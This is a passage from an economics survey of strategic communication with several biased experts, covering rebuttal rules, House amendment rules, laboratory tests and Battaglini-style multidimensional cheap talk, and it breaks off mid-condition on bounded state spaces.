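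One way to build the equilibrium, with biases of −0.2 and +0.2, is as follows:

1. Expert 1 either names a state of at most 0.4 or says only that θ is higher than that.
2. If he names a state, expert 2 can object, and the decision-maker applies the test described above. She ignores any rebuttal.
3. If he says that θ is above 0.4, expert 2 names the state. Expert 1 can then agree, or ask for an action at least 0.4 lower than the state expert 2 named. If he does the latter, she follows him.

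Suppose θ is 0.8 and expert 1 wants an action of 0.6. Expert 1 says that θ is above 0.4, and expert 2 should now report 0.8. If expert 2 exaggerates and reports 0.85, expert 1 can ask for 0.45, which he prefers because it is closer to 0.6. The exaggeration then lowers the action from 0.8 to 0.45. If expert 2 is honest, expert 1 can ask for at most 0.4. That is as far from 0.6 as 0.8 is, so he agrees with expert 2.

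Expert 1 also has to be honest at the start, and neither of the following lies helps him. If he names 0.3 when the state is 0.8, expert 2 objects and gets an action of 1. If he says the state is above 0.4 when it is 0.3, expert 2 names 0.4. The decision-maker treats a report of 0.4 or less at this stage as 0.4 and allows no rebuttal, so expert 1 gets a higher action than he would have got by telling the truth.

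Rebuttal doesn't restore full revelation when the experts' biases are alike. Expert 1 then speaks last, and because he wanted the exaggeration, he won't use his reply to correct it. Rebuttal also doesn't always help when the experts have no shared bias. Malavolti, Loss and Vergé study a yes-or-no decision and experts without a systematic bias. In their model, consulting two experts in turn improves on consulting one, but further rounds add nothing. The deterrent in Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium is an action that overshoots what the objecting expert wants, and a decision with only two options rarely allows such an action.

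### When the experts can be wrong

Austen-Smith (1993), in *Interested Experts and Policy Advice*, found the opposite ranking in his model, where experts reveal more when they speak in turn than when they report together. Valsecchi (2008), in *Learning from Experts*, notes that whether the experts' biases are alike or opposed also matters little in Austen-Smith's model, although it is decisive in Krishna and Morgan's.

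In Austen-Smith's model, the state has two possible values, and each expert receives one of two signals, which may be wrong. Given the state, the experts' signals are independent. Honest experts therefore sometimes disagree, so a mismatch between simultaneous reports no longer proves that somebody lied.

Speaking in turn, meanwhile, has an advantage of its own, because the second expert knows how far his report will move the action. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose θ is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and each signal is right three times out of four. The decision-maker's best action is the probability she gives to θ being 1. If she knew both signals, she would choose:

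| Signals | Her action |
|---|---|
| both 0 | 0.045 |
| one of each | 0.30 |
| both 1 | 0.794 |

Expert 1 has a bias of 0.1 and expert 2 a bias of 0.2, so both want a higher action than the decision maker does. Suppose expert 1 honestly reports a signal of 1, and expert 2 has received a 0. If expert 2 is honest, the action is 0.30. He wants 0.50, but claiming a 1 would move the action to 0.794, which is further away, so he tells the truth. If expert 1 has instead reported a 0, honesty leads to an action of 0.045. Expert 2 wants 0.245, and a lie would bring the action closer, to 0.30. He would therefore lie, so the decision maker ignores him in that case.

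When the experts report at the same time, expert 2 doesn't know which of these situations he is in. After receiving a 0, he thinks expert 1 has probably received a 0 too, and on balance he expects to gain by lying. If neither expert randomizes, the decision maker can then learn only one expert's signal. When they speak in turn, she learns expert 1's signal every time and expert 2's whenever expert 1 has reported a 1. Expert 1 still has no reason to lie, and the decision maker's expected loss falls from 0.164 to 0.140.

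In both models, the second expert hears the first report and can tailor his own to it. When the experts know θ exactly, he does this to support a lie that he would otherwise have exposed. In the example, he learns from the first report when a lie would overshoot, so he is honest in cases where he would otherwise have lied.

Binary signals also make honesty easier to sustain, because an expert can't exaggerate slightly. He can only claim the opposite of what he saw.

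Uncertainty about the experts' motives does not by itself favour speaking in turn. In *Advice from Multiple Experts*, Li gives an example where both experts know the state perfectly but each one's bias is private. Simultaneous reports convey the most, followed by reports in turn. Letting the second expert only block the first one's message conveys the least, though the decision-maker still does moderately well with a single message. Open reporting in turn can also do worse than simultaneous reporting when the decision-maker is trying to find out whom to trust. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a judge hears two speakers and wants to identify the quack. Over a range of the model's parameters, the judge does worse in every truth-telling equilibrium when the second speaker can hear the first than when both report at the same time.

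## Legislative committees and rules on amending their bills

In the models above, the decision-maker hears the experts and then does whatever she thinks best. A legislature can instead commit to some limits on its choice. In the US House of Representatives, a committee usually studies a bill before the full chamber votes on it, and the chamber often agrees not to amend what the committee sends back. The chamber sets its own rules by majority vote, so it is puzzling that a majority would give up the right to change a bill.

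According to the informational theory of legislatures, a chamber gets better advice if it can't rewrite a committee's bill. Committee members know more than the chamber about what a policy will do, but they may want a different result. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) argue in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* that this restriction gives a committee more reason to learn the facts and act on them openly. In this report's terms, the committee is the expert, the chamber is the decision-maker, and θ is the policy the chamber would choose if it knew what the committee knows.

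The theory compares three rules:

- Under the open rule, the chamber may amend the bill freely, so the bill is only cheap talk.
- Under the closed rule, the chamber must choose between the bill and the status quo.
- Under the modified rule, two committee members each propose a bill, and the chamber chooses one of the two bills or the status quo.

A closed rule works only if the chamber keeps its promise not to amend the committee's bill. Gilligan and Krehbiel note that the House made such promises more credible by giving procedural powers to the Speaker, party leaders and the Rules Committee, which sets the terms for debating a bill. They trace the practice to the late nineteenth century. From 1868 the House could take up and pass a measure on a single motion, and in each year from 1877 to 1879 it passed major bills under motions that allowed neither amendments nor debate.

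### One committee

Suppose an agriculture committee knows how much farmers will earn from the market, but the chamber doesn't. The right subsidy depends on those earnings, and the committee wants a somewhat larger one. Under the open rule, this is the game with one biased expert. With a bias of 0.1, the committee can send only two messages, and the chamber's expected loss is 0.0308.

Now suppose the chamber adopts a closed rule and the status quo is 0.5, the middle of the scale. Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium then has the following outcomes:

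| State | The committee's bill | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | θ + 0.1, its ideal | θ + 0.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | a bill that the chamber rejects | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| above 0.8 | θ + 0.1, its ideal | θ + 0.1 |

If θ is 0.3, the committee proposes 0.4. The chamber can work out that θ is 0.3 and would amend the bill if it could, but its only alternative is the status quo of 0.5, which is worse. The committee therefore loses nothing by revealing the state. When θ is nearer the status quo, the chamber has less to lose by rejecting the bill, and the committee becomes vague again. When the committee proposes 0.9, the chamber learns only that θ is between 0.6 and 0.8. θ then averages 0.7, which is as far from 0.5 as from 0.9, so the chamber is willing to accept the bill.

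For a small bias b, the chamber's expected loss is

b² + 16b³/3,

or 0.0153 when b is 0.1, half its loss under the open rule. The first term is what Gilligan and Krehbiel call a distributional loss: policy is higher than the chamber wants by b on average, which benefits the committee. The second is an informational loss, which comes from policy varying around that average and hurts both sides. The open rule has no distributional loss, because the chamber always corrects for the bias it expects, but its informational loss is larger unless the bias is fairly big. By their formulas, the closed rule is better for the chamber when the bias is below about 0.16, assuming that the committee is informed under either rule.

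The committee may not know θ, however, because in their model it must incur a cost to learn it. With a bias of 0.1, learning θ reduces the committee's own loss by 0.0525 under the open rule and by 0.088 under the closed rule. If the cost lies between those figures, the committee learns θ only under the closed rule, and the chamber's loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0153. Under the open rule, the chamber benefits from the committee's expertise as much as the committee does, but the committee bears the whole cost.

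This part of the argument assumes that the chamber could use the committee's knowledge to write a different bill. If the knowledge only improves the committee's own bill, amendments are less of a threat. An open rule may then encourage the committee to put in more effort, because the chamber will leave a bill alone only if it is clearly better than anything the chamber could write itself.

### Two members with opposite biases

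In 1989 Gilligan and Krehbiel extended the theory to a committee with two informed members, one wanting a higher policy than the chamber and the other a lower one, with biases of the same size. In their open-rule equilibrium, described earlier, the chamber treats disagreement as uninformative and falls back on 0.5, with a loss of 16b³/3.

Under the closed rule, member 1, who wants a higher policy, writes the bill, and member 2 can only make a speech. Battaglini and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which the chamber passes the bill if member 2 supports it and otherwise keeps the status quo. Member 1 usually proposes his ideal policy, but sometimes he has to compromise. Suppose the status quo is 0.5, the biases are +0.1 and −0.1, and θ is 0.75. Member 1 wants 0.85 and member 2 wants 0.65. Member 2 prefers the status quo to 0.85, so member 1 proposes 0.80, which member 2 likes exactly as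 much as 0.5. Member 1 compromises in this way when θ is between 0.6 and 0.8. When θ is between 0.4 and 0.6, the two can't agree on a change, and the status quo remains.

With these biases, the chamber loses 0.0073 under the closed rule and 0.0053 under the open rule. About half of the closed-rule loss is distributional, because member 1 uses his control of the bill to move policy toward his own preference. With biases of +0.2 and −0.2, the chamber loses 0.0187 under the closed rule and 0.0427 under the open rule, so the closed rule is better. The two rules are equally good when b is 1/8.

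If a committee has a single member, the chamber should use the closed rule when that member's bias is small, but if it has two opposed members who play Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, the chamber should use the closed rule when their biases are large.

### Krishna and Morgan's amendments

Krishna and Morgan overturned this comparison in their 2001 paper on legislative rules by looking for the most informative equilibrium under each rule. Under the open rule, as explained earlier, two opposed members can reveal everything if neither bias exceeds 1/4, so the chamber's loss can be zero, which is impossible under the closed rule.

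To see why, suppose the biases are again +0.1 and −0.1, the status quo is 0.5, and member 1 writes the bill. If the chamber always got the right policy, it would accept a bill of 0.55 when θ is 0.55. But member 1 would also like to propose 0.55 when θ is 0.47, and only member 2 can warn the chamber. If his warning makes the chamber reject the bill, member 2 will give the same warning when θ is 0.55, because he prefers 0.5. If the chamber ignores the warning, member 1 can pass the bill when θ is 0.47. The best closed-rule equilibrium that Krishna and Morgan found has a loss of 4b³/3, or 0.0013 here. This equilibrium has no distributional loss, so the closed rule need not favour the member who writes the bill.

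The modified rule still limits what the chamber can do, but it restores full efficiency because a second bill can serve as a threat. When θ is 0.47, member 1 could propose 0.47 and member 2 could propose 0.67, which is far above what member 2 wants. The chamber adopts member 1's bill if member 2's is exactly 0.2 higher, and otherwise adopts the higher of the two. If member 1 proposes 0.55 instead, the chamber adopts 0.67, which is as far from his ideal of 0.57 as 0.47 is, so he gains nothing. Member 2 can only raise the policy by deviating, so he has no reason to deviate either. For states above 0.8, member 2's bill would be off the scale, and the members would need another arrangement.

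Krishna and Morgan also revisited committees whose members all want the same thing. In the theory, such a committee counts as one expert, so the chamber can't use the lower-report rule to play its members off against each other. No rule then allows full revelation, but the committee conveys more information under the closed rule than under the open one. Krishna and Morgan find that this gain outweighs the distributional loss however far apart the committee's and the chamber's preferences are, whereas in Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium it did so only for smaller biases.

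Keith Krehbiel replied in the same issue of the journal with *Plausibility of Signals by a Heterogeneous Committee* (2001). He accepts that the results for like-minded committees leave the earlier empirical predictions largely intact, and concentrates on opposed members. He considers signalling "distinctly less plausible" in Krishna and Morgan's main equilibrium than in the earlier equilibria. Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium does rely on the strange beliefs about near-agreement described above, and it is easier to imagine a legislator treating disagreement as uninformative.

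Krehbiel also objects on empirical grounds. If opposed members can reveal everything under an open rule, the chamber has no informational reason to restrict amendments to their bills, yet he cites evidence from Congress that diverse committees tend to get restrictive rules. This evidence against Krishna and Morgan is weaker than it may seem, because a chamber may restrict amendments for reasons unrelated to information, and their theorem shows only that a fully revealing equilibrium exists, not that legislators play it. Battaglini and colleagues add that the field studies conflict, and that researchers can rarely judge whether a committee was candid because they don't know what its members knew.

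### A laboratory test

Battaglini and colleagues ran their experiment in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the state. They recruited undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, 320 for the main sessions and 233 for further checks. In each round, a computer drew a number from 0 to 100. Two participants saw it and sent messages to a third, who chose an action. The senders' biases were plus and minus 10 in some sessions and plus and minus 20 in others. Some groups used the open rule and some the closed rule, with a status quo of 50. A third set of groups used the open rule with only one informed member. Participants played 30 rounds, and in the main sessions their partners changed at random.

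The results for the open rule look more like Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium than full revelation. When the state rose by 10 points, the action rose by about 8.5 points with the smaller biases and 6.0 with the larger ones. Under full revelation, it would have risen by 10 in both cases. Receivers also chose 50 disproportionately often. With the larger biases, 10.7 per cent of actions were within half a point of 50, although only 0.5 per cent of states were. Receivers punished disagreement harshly enough to support Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium in only about half of the states.

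The table compares the two theories' predictions with the receiver's average loss in one of the follow-up checks, where the same people stayed together for all 30 rounds. Losses are 10,000 times what they would be on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Bias | Gilligan and Krehbiel | Krishna and Morgan | Observed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two members, open rule | 10 | 53 | 0 | 46 |
| Two members, open rule | 20 | 427 | 0 | 285 |
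| Two members, closed rule | 10 | 73 | 13 | 101 |
| Two members, closed rule | 20 | 187 | 107 | 296 |
| One member, open rule | 10 | 308 | 308 | 111 |
| One member, open rule | 20 | 608 | 608 | 501 |

Each of these averages comes from only six to ten groups, but the overall pattern matches the main sessions. Larger biases made receivers worse off under both rules. With the smaller biases, receivers did better under the open rule, as both theories predict. With the larger biases, Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium predicts that receivers do much better under the closed rule, but the experiment found no such advantage. The results therefore support their account of how people respond to disagreement, but not their claim that a closed rule conveys more information.

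The experiment leaves the 1987 argument for closed rules largely untested. The experimenters gave the informed participants their information, so the results couldn't show whether a closed rule encourages committees to acquire it. They also imposed the rules, whereas a real chamber would choose them.

### Sending a bill to members who disagree

The two-member model also gives a reason for sending a bill to members or committees with different interests, which is called heterogeneous referral. Under the open rule with a bias of 0.1, adding a second member with an opposing bias reduces the chamber's predicted loss from 0.0308 to 0.0053, even in Gilligan and Krehbiel's less informative equilibrium.

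The experimental support for this is mixed. In the main sessions, receivers under the open rule did not do better with two opposed members than with one by a statistically significant margin. One reason is that a single member was more informative than the theory predicts, with an average loss of 134 at a bias of 10 and 383 at a bias of 20, against predictions of 308 and 608. Another is that receivers tended to follow a single recommendation but often ignored both when two conflicted, which Battaglini and colleagues call the "confusion effect". In groups that stayed together, the second member helped when the biases were small, reducing the average loss from 111 to 46. Receivers may need experience with the same members before they can use a disagreement between them.

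Since 1974, the U.S. House has allowed the Speaker to refer a bill to more than one committee. The theory recommends committees that disagree with a bill's supporters only in some cases. In *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries*, Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues (2013) model a chamber that gets its information from an interest group through a committee, and chooses both the committee and the rule for amending its bill. If the group's bias is small, the chamber should pick a committee that shares it and use a closed rule. If the bias is moderate, the chamber should still use a closed rule but pick a committee whose position is between the group's and its own. It should pick a committee that leans the other way only if the group's bias is large, and then it should use an open rule.

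Ambrus, Sándor and You (2012), in *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation*, compared an earlier version of this model with House records from 2001 to 2011. They used each bill's sponsor as a stand-in for the interest group and estimated everyone's preferences from their votes. Closed rules were almost universal for sponsors with biases near zero and very rare for those with the largest biases. When a bill fell under several committees, the House had just over three potential lead committees on average. It usually chose the committee closest to the sponsor, unless the sponsor's bias was very large.

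Both findings fit the model, but they give little evidence that heterogeneous referral is a common way of getting information. The lead committee was usually an ally of the sponsor, and the comparison can't show whether the chamber learned anything more from the other committees. In practice, the House parliamentarians recommend committees based on a bill's subject. Ambrus and colleagues also report much variation that the theory doesn't explain.

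Party control could also explain part of the pattern. The measure of bias is the sponsor's distance from the majority leader, not from the chamber's median member, whose vote decides in the informational theory. A sponsor with a small bias is therefore someone who votes like the majority leader, and party leaders have a reason to protect that person's bills from amendment. They can do so through the Rules Committee. The Congressional Research Service (2010) calls it the "arm of the leadership" and notes that important bills almost always reach the House floor under one of its special rules.

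## Two experts and several dimensions

So far, each decision has been a single number, such as the size of a subsidy, but many decisions have several parts. When the US House debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, it had to weigh public health against jobs in the car industry, and the lobbies on both sides knew more than it did. Battaglini uses this example to introduce a model in which the state has two or more dimensions. In that model, two experts can reveal everything no matter how biased they are, and the decision-maker doesn't need strange beliefs to keep them honest.

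### Asking each expert about what the other would distort

Suppose the decision-maker must adjust two budgets, one for schools and one for hospitals. The state is now a pair of numbers, θ = (θ₁, θ₂), giving the best change to each budget. Her action y = (y₁, y₂) is also a pair, and her loss is the squared distance between y and θ. Expert 1 has the bias b₁ = (3, 1), so he wants the change to be 3 higher than θ₁ for schools and 1 higher than θ₂ for hospitals. Expert 2 has the bias b₂ = (1, 2). Both observe θ, and they report at the same time.

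The decision-maker proceeds as follows:

1. She asks expert 2 for b₁·θ, which is 3θ₁ + θ₂. This number measures how far θ lies in the direction in which expert 1 wants to push her.
2. She asks expert 1 for b₂·θ, which is θ₁ + 2θ₂. This measures how far θ lies in expert 2's preferred direction.
3. She treats the two answers as a pair of equations and solves them for y.

If θ is (2, 5), expert 2 reports 11 and expert 1 reports 12. She solves

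3y₁ + y₂ = 11 and y₁ + 2y₂ = 12,

and the only solution is (2, 5).

Expert 1 would prefer (5, 6). But expert 2's report fixes 3y₁ + y₂ at 11, and at (5, 6) it would be 21. By changing his own report, expert 1 can only move the action along the line 3y₁ + y₂ = 11:

| Expert 1 reports | Action | Expert 1's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | (3, 2) | 20 |
| 12 (the truth) | (2, 5) | 10 |
| 17 | (1, 8) | 20 |

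This line is perpendicular to b₁, so the shortest path to it from expert 1's ideal runs back along b₁ and ends at the true state, (2, 5). Expert 2 can likewise move the action only along a line perpendicular to b₂, and his best point on that line is also (2, 5).

If both biases are 100 times larger, expert 1 wants 300 more for schools and 100 more for hospitals. The honest reports become 1,100 and 1,200, but the solution is still (2, 5) because both equations are multiplied by 100. Expert 1's loss rises to 100,000 if he tells the truth and to 100,010 if he tells a lie that leads to (1, 8). Lying still adds 10 to his loss because it moves the action at right angles to the direction of his bias.

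The decision maker's questions are simplest when each expert is biased on only one dimension. If expert 1 only wants more for schools and expert 2 only wants more for hospitals, she asks expert 1 about hospitals and expert 2 about schools. In the account of the Clean Air Act debate that Battaglini quotes, supporters of tighter rules talked mostly about health and the environment, and opponents talked mostly about unemployment. The two sides specialised, but unlike in the schools and hospitals example, each apparently chose the subject on which it had the stronger bias.

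### Why she needs no threats

On one dimension, both experts report the same quantity, so their reports can conflict, and the decision-maker's response to a conflict keeps them honest. Here each expert reports a different quantity. Any pair of reports gives two lines that cross at exactly one point, which is a possible state. The reports are therefore never incompatible, so Bayes' rule determines the decision-maker's beliefs after every pair. A small lie produces a small error instead of an extreme punishment, and that error makes the liar worse off.

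Unlike the lower-report rule, this equilibrium also resists collusion. In the example, both experts prefer the action (3, 7) to (2, 5), and she would choose it if they agreed beforehand to report 17 and 16. But if expert 2 keeps the agreement, expert 1 does better by reporting 14.5, which moves the action to (3.5, 5.5). Battaglini proves that no such agreement is stable when losses are squared. Expert 1 is content with his report only if the action lies on the line through θ in the direction of b₁; for expert 2, the direction is b₂. The two lines meet only at θ, so at any other action at least one expert would want to change his report.

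Full revelation is possible without squared losses, as long as each expert likes the truth best among the actions he can bring about. Suppose expert 1 still wants (5, 6) but cares four times as much about schools as about hospitals. His indifference curve through θ, the set of actions he likes as much as θ, is then an ellipse instead of a circle. The decision-maker needs the line that just touches this curve at θ, so she asks expert 2 for 12θ₁ + θ₂ instead of 3θ₁ + θ₂. Battaglini shows that this works for any strictly concave preferences (those whose indifference curves bulge outward around the ideal), provided that the lines touching the two experts' curves at θ are different. The preferences must also depend only on the gap between the action and the state, so that the same questions work in every state.

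### Direction instead of distance

Battaglini concludes that full revelation is generally possible "even when the conflict of interest is arbitrarily large". In the study of Congress, Krehbiel had proposed an "outlier principle" that a committee tells the chamber less as its preferences become more extreme. Krehbiel also found that about a third of House committees, including Armed Services and Foreign Affairs, differed significantly from the chamber. If policy has one dimension, such committees are hard to explain as sources of information. With several dimensions, an extreme committee can be as informative as a moderate one if another expert is biased in a different direction. Battaglini therefore suggests that researchers look at how the experts' biases differ from one another as well as how far each expert is from the chamber. He accepts that this doesn't refute the rival view that committees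 exist to win benefits for their members.

The result requires four conditions. First, the biases must not be parallel. If b₂ were (6, 2) or (−3, −1), both questions would be about 3θ₁ + θ₂, and she would have only one equation. She could still use threats, as in one dimension, but she would need beliefs that support them. In theory any angle between the biases is enough, but if they are nearly parallel, a small error in a report causes a large error in the action.

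The set of states must also be unbounded. Otherwise a lie could make the two lines cross at a point she knows is impossible.

Both experts must know θ exactly. If expert 2 could give only a rough value for 3θ₁ + θ₂, expert 1's answer would also affect the decision maker's belief about that number, and expert 1 would have a reason to distort his answer.

Finally, the decision-maker must know the direction of each bias. Suppose expert 1's bias is (3, 2), but she thinks it is (3, 1) and asks the same questions as before. If expert 2 reports 11, expert 1's best available action is (1.7, 5.9) instead of (2, 5). If expert 1's bias is (300, 200), it is (−28, 95). So the size of a bias is irrelevant only when she has its direction exactly right. The experts need less information than she does. Each must understand the questions and trust the other to answer honestly, but doesn't need to know the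 size of the other's bias. Nafziger and two co-authors (2019) allow for a decision-maker who is unsure of both the directions and the sizes of the biases, and give a geometric condition for full revelation to remain possible.

Two experts are still enough when there are more than two dimensions. Expert 2 reports the single number b₁·θ, and expert 1 reports everything else the decision maker needs to locate θ. The decision maker only has to choose expert 1's questions so that expert 2's answer moves the action at right angles to b₂.

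### What one expert can say about several dimensions

Battaglini's model adds both a dimension and an expert, but the extra dimension can help even when the decision maker consults only one expert. If he always wants more of everything, he has nothing credible to say about a single dimension, but with two he can make a comparison, such as "schools need the money more than hospitals do". This helps his case on one dimension and hurts it on the other, so the decision maker has some reason to believe him. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, give conditions under which an expert can credibly rank several issues.

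Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, extend the idea to cases where the expert favours one dimension over another. They assume that what he wants doesn't depend on the state at all. One of their examples is a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It gains viewers when the audience thinks either scandal is serious, but it gains four times as much from the first. If the audience's estimates are a₁ and a₂, the network's payoff is

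4a₁ + a₂.

If every combination is equally likely, the audience starts with estimates of 0.5 and 0.5. Draw the possible combinations as a square, with the first scandal on the horizontal axis, and divide it by a line through the centre. The network tells the audience only which side of the line the truth is on. A line with a slope of about 0.36 gives these results:

| Message | Estimate for scandal 1 | Estimate for scandal 2 | Network's payoff |
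|---|---|---|---|
| above the line | 0.44 | 0.74 | 2.5 |
| below the line | 0.56 | 0.26 | 2.5 |

The network gains nothing by lying, because the two messages are worth the same to it. The audience discounts claims about the first scandal, which the network is more eager to promote, so playing up that scandal raises the audience's estimate of it by only 0.06. The messages still reduce the audience's expected squared error, summed over the two scandals, from 0.167 to 0.106.

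A suitable line always exists. Turning the line through 180 degrees swaps the meanings of the two messages, so the message that was better for the network becomes the worse one. At some angle in between, the two must be equally good. The network can then divide each half in the same way, and divide the pieces again. When the payoff is a weighted sum, as here, all the resulting messages give the network the same payoff, and Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that the expert can reveal almost everything on all dimensions but one.

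The expert may benefit from this too. In another of their examples, a seller has two products of unknown quality and a customer who may buy neither. If the seller truthfully says which product is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

*Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, by Levy and Razin, is much less optimistic. As in earlier sections, the expert's ideal action is the state plus a bias. He and the decision-maker agree about the direction perpendicular to his bias, but he cannot always be honest about it, because news about this direction usually changes what she believes about the other. Suppose a defence ministry and the treasury agree on how to split a budget between ships and aircraft, but the ministry wants a larger total. If years that call for more aircraft also tend to be expensive years, a report in favour of aircraft also leads the treasury to approve a larger total. A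 ministry that cares enough about the total will then ask for aircraft every year, and the treasury will ignore its reports.

The two papers reach different conclusions because their experts break ties differently. When the network's messages are worth the same to it, it doesn't mind which one it sends, so it can follow any dividing line. An expert with a very large bias in the direction (4, 1) also chooses the message with the highest value of 4a₁ + a₂, but when two messages tie, he prefers the one that brings the action closer to his ideal. This forces the dividing line to be parallel to his bias, with a slope of 0.25. A line through the centre with that slope gives messages worth about 2.58 and 2.42 to him, so he would always send the better one and she would learn nothing from him.

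Levy and Razin's working paper argues that when the bias is large enough, such an expert can convey information only in knife-edge cases, for example when the agreed and disputed directions are statistically independent. The published version, *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2007), claims only that communication is bounded. Levy and Razin's supplement states the bound for a wide class of preferences. Her best guess about the disputed direction varies with what she knows about the agreed one. If that guess crosses its overall average k times, a sufficiently biased expert can lead her to at most k different actions, apart from events of negligible probability. If the guess rises steadily, k is 1 and he conveys almost nothing.

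Chakraborty and Harbaugh reply that an expert with a very large bias is almost the same as their network. If he used the network's dividing line, he would sometimes gain by lying, but only a tiny amount compared with the loss he suffers anyway. The disagreement therefore matters only if experts pursue very small advantages. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's assumption seems to suit a salesperson on commission, who wants the sale whatever the product is like, while Levy and Razin's seems to suit a ministry that wants the right policy plus a bit more.

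Even on the optimistic view, a single expert leaves one dimension unrevealed. Levy and Razin explain that a second expert solves this problem because, in Battaglini's construction, the decision-maker learns the disputed number from expert 2, so nothing expert 1 says can change her mind about it. With the extra dimension, each expert has a question he is willing to answer honestly, and the other expert's report prevents his answer from affecting anything else. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, confirmed in laboratory games that two senders convey more information than one in a similar setting.

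### When the experts speak in turn

The two experts in the example couldn't collude on the action (3, 7) because expert 1 would have broken the agreement. If expert 1 speaks first and expert 2 hears him, they can reach (3, 7) without an agreement. Expert 1 reports 17 instead of 12, which lets expert 2 choose any action on the line y₁ + 2y₂ = 17. Expert 2's ideal, (3, 7), is on that line, so he reports 16 to get it. His loss falls from 5 to 0 and expert 1's falls from 10 to 5, while the decision-maker's rises from 0 to 5.

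No other set of questions would prevent this. In any fully revealing equilibrium, expert 1 can behave as if the state were (3, 7), and expert 2 can then reply as he would in that state. The action is (3, 7), which is just what expert 2 wants, so he has no reason to expose the lie. Miura (2014), in *Multidimensional cheap talk with sequential messages*, gives the general rule for two dimensions and an unbounded set of states. Experts who speak in turn can reveal everything if and only if

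b₁·b₂ ≤ 0,

which means that the angle between their biases is at least 90 degrees. Miura calls such biases opposing. In the example, b₁·b₂ is 5 and the angle is 45 degrees, so the experts count as like-minded even though they disagree about which budget matters more.

Battaglini's questions still work when asked in turn if the angle is exactly 90 degrees. For wider angles, the decision-maker needs something closer to Krishna and Morgan's test, in which she ignores any objection from expert 2 that would benefit him even if expert 1 had been honest. Miura (2012), in *Strategic Communication Games*, shows that this test isn't enough on two dimensions unless the biases point in exactly opposite directions, because opposed experts may still find a compromise. For instance, two experts who disagree about the total tax on alcohol might both accept a wine tax that is too low and a whisky tax that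 is too high. Expert 1 could then misreport in a way that lets expert 2 propose the compromise and pass the test.

Miura makes the test stricter. The decision-maker also ignores an objection if it would move the action in a direction that suits expert 1. Expert 2 can then overrule expert 1 only in ways that expert 1 dislikes, so expert 1 gains nothing by inviting an objection. *Sequential cheap talks* (Kawai, 2015) also gives a necessary and sufficient condition for full revelation when experts speak in turn, and Miura notes that an earlier version of Kawai's work goes beyond squared losses.

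With more than two experts, the decision maker needs only one pair whose biases are at least 90 degrees apart. If all her experts' biases are closer together than that, as in the example, she has to keep the experts from hearing each other's reports before giving their own.

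## When the set of possible states is bounded

Battaglini's two questions work on an unbounded plane because any two answers, true or false, identify a state that could be the right one. Most real decisions have limits, however. Budgets are finite, towns have boundaries, and some policies would be wrong whatever the facts are. Ambrus and Takahashi study how much two experts can reveal under such limits. Both experts again observe the state exactly and report at the same time, and everyone knows both biases.

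### A budget that has to add up

Their example is a policymaker who must divide a fixed budget among education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education than is best for her, and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. If the budget is 1, the state can be written as the pair (education, military), and healthcare gets the rest. Under Battaglini's method, she asks each analyst about the other's cause, so the left-wing analyst reports how much the military should get and the right-wing analyst reports how much education should get.

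Suppose the analysts report 0.3 for the military and 0.8 for education. The total is 1.1, which exceeds the whole budget, so at least one analyst has lied and she can't follow both reports. If negative spending were possible, she would set healthcare at −0.1 and the method would still work. Since it isn't, she needs another response that keeps both analysts honest.

Say each analyst wants 0.2 more for his own cause. Two of the lies that could have led to these reports are:

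- The right division is (0.8, 0), and the left-wing analyst has overstated the military's share.
- The right division is (0.5, 0.3), and the right-wing analyst has overstated education's share.

In both cases, the liar would have lost 0.2², or 0.04, by telling the truth. The table shows what he loses by lying under four possible responses.

| Education, military, healthcare | Left-wing analyst's loss in the first case | Right-wing analyst's loss in the second case |
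|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last response gives the right-wing analyst what he wants, so it rewards his lie. The other three deter both lies because they give education no more than 0.8 and the military no more than 0.3. If the left-wing analyst is lying, 0.8 is the true figure for education, and he gains only if education gets more than that. Likewise, if the right-wing analyst is lying, 0.3 is the true figure for the military, and he gains only if the military gets more. She can therefore cut either item until the total fits, and neither analyst gains by lying, however large his bias. In an earlier draft, Ambrus and Takahashi note that the example also works if each item has a guaranteed minimum, in which case the analysts are arguing about the rest of the money.

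Full revelation is still possible here, even though the limit on the budget breaks Battaglini's method. A different pair of biases can prevent it. Suppose the right-wing analyst wants 0.6 more for the military, taken from education, while the left-wing analyst wants 0.6 more for education. Each now reports the whole state. The left-wing analyst reports that everything should go to education, and the right-wing analyst reports that everything should go to healthcare.

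Every division of the budget rewards one of the two possible lies. If the right-wing analyst is lying, everything should go to education, and he would prefer any other division, so the only way to deter him is to give education the whole budget. If the left-wing analyst is lying, everything should go to healthcare, but he wants education to get 0.6 of the budget. Giving education the whole budget exceeds his ideal by 0.4, while the truth would have left education 0.6 below it, so he gains by lying.

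### Two circles on a map

Ambrus and Takahashi extend Battaglini's condition for one dimension to sets of any shape. The condition is easiest to see in a drawing of the set of possible states, where expert 1 reports the point θ and expert 2 reports θ′. If expert 1 is lying, the true state is θ′ and his ideal action is θ′ + b₁. He prefers every action inside the circle centered on that ideal and passing through θ′ to the action he would get by telling the truth. If expert 2 is lying, the true state is θ, and his circle is centered on θ + b₂ and passes through θ. The decision maker's response has to lie outside both circles.

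Write B(x, r) for the inside of a circle with centre x and radius r, Θ for the set of possible states, and co(Θ) for its convex hull, which is the set with any gaps and dents filled in. Full revelation is possible if and only if, for every pair of states θ and θ′,

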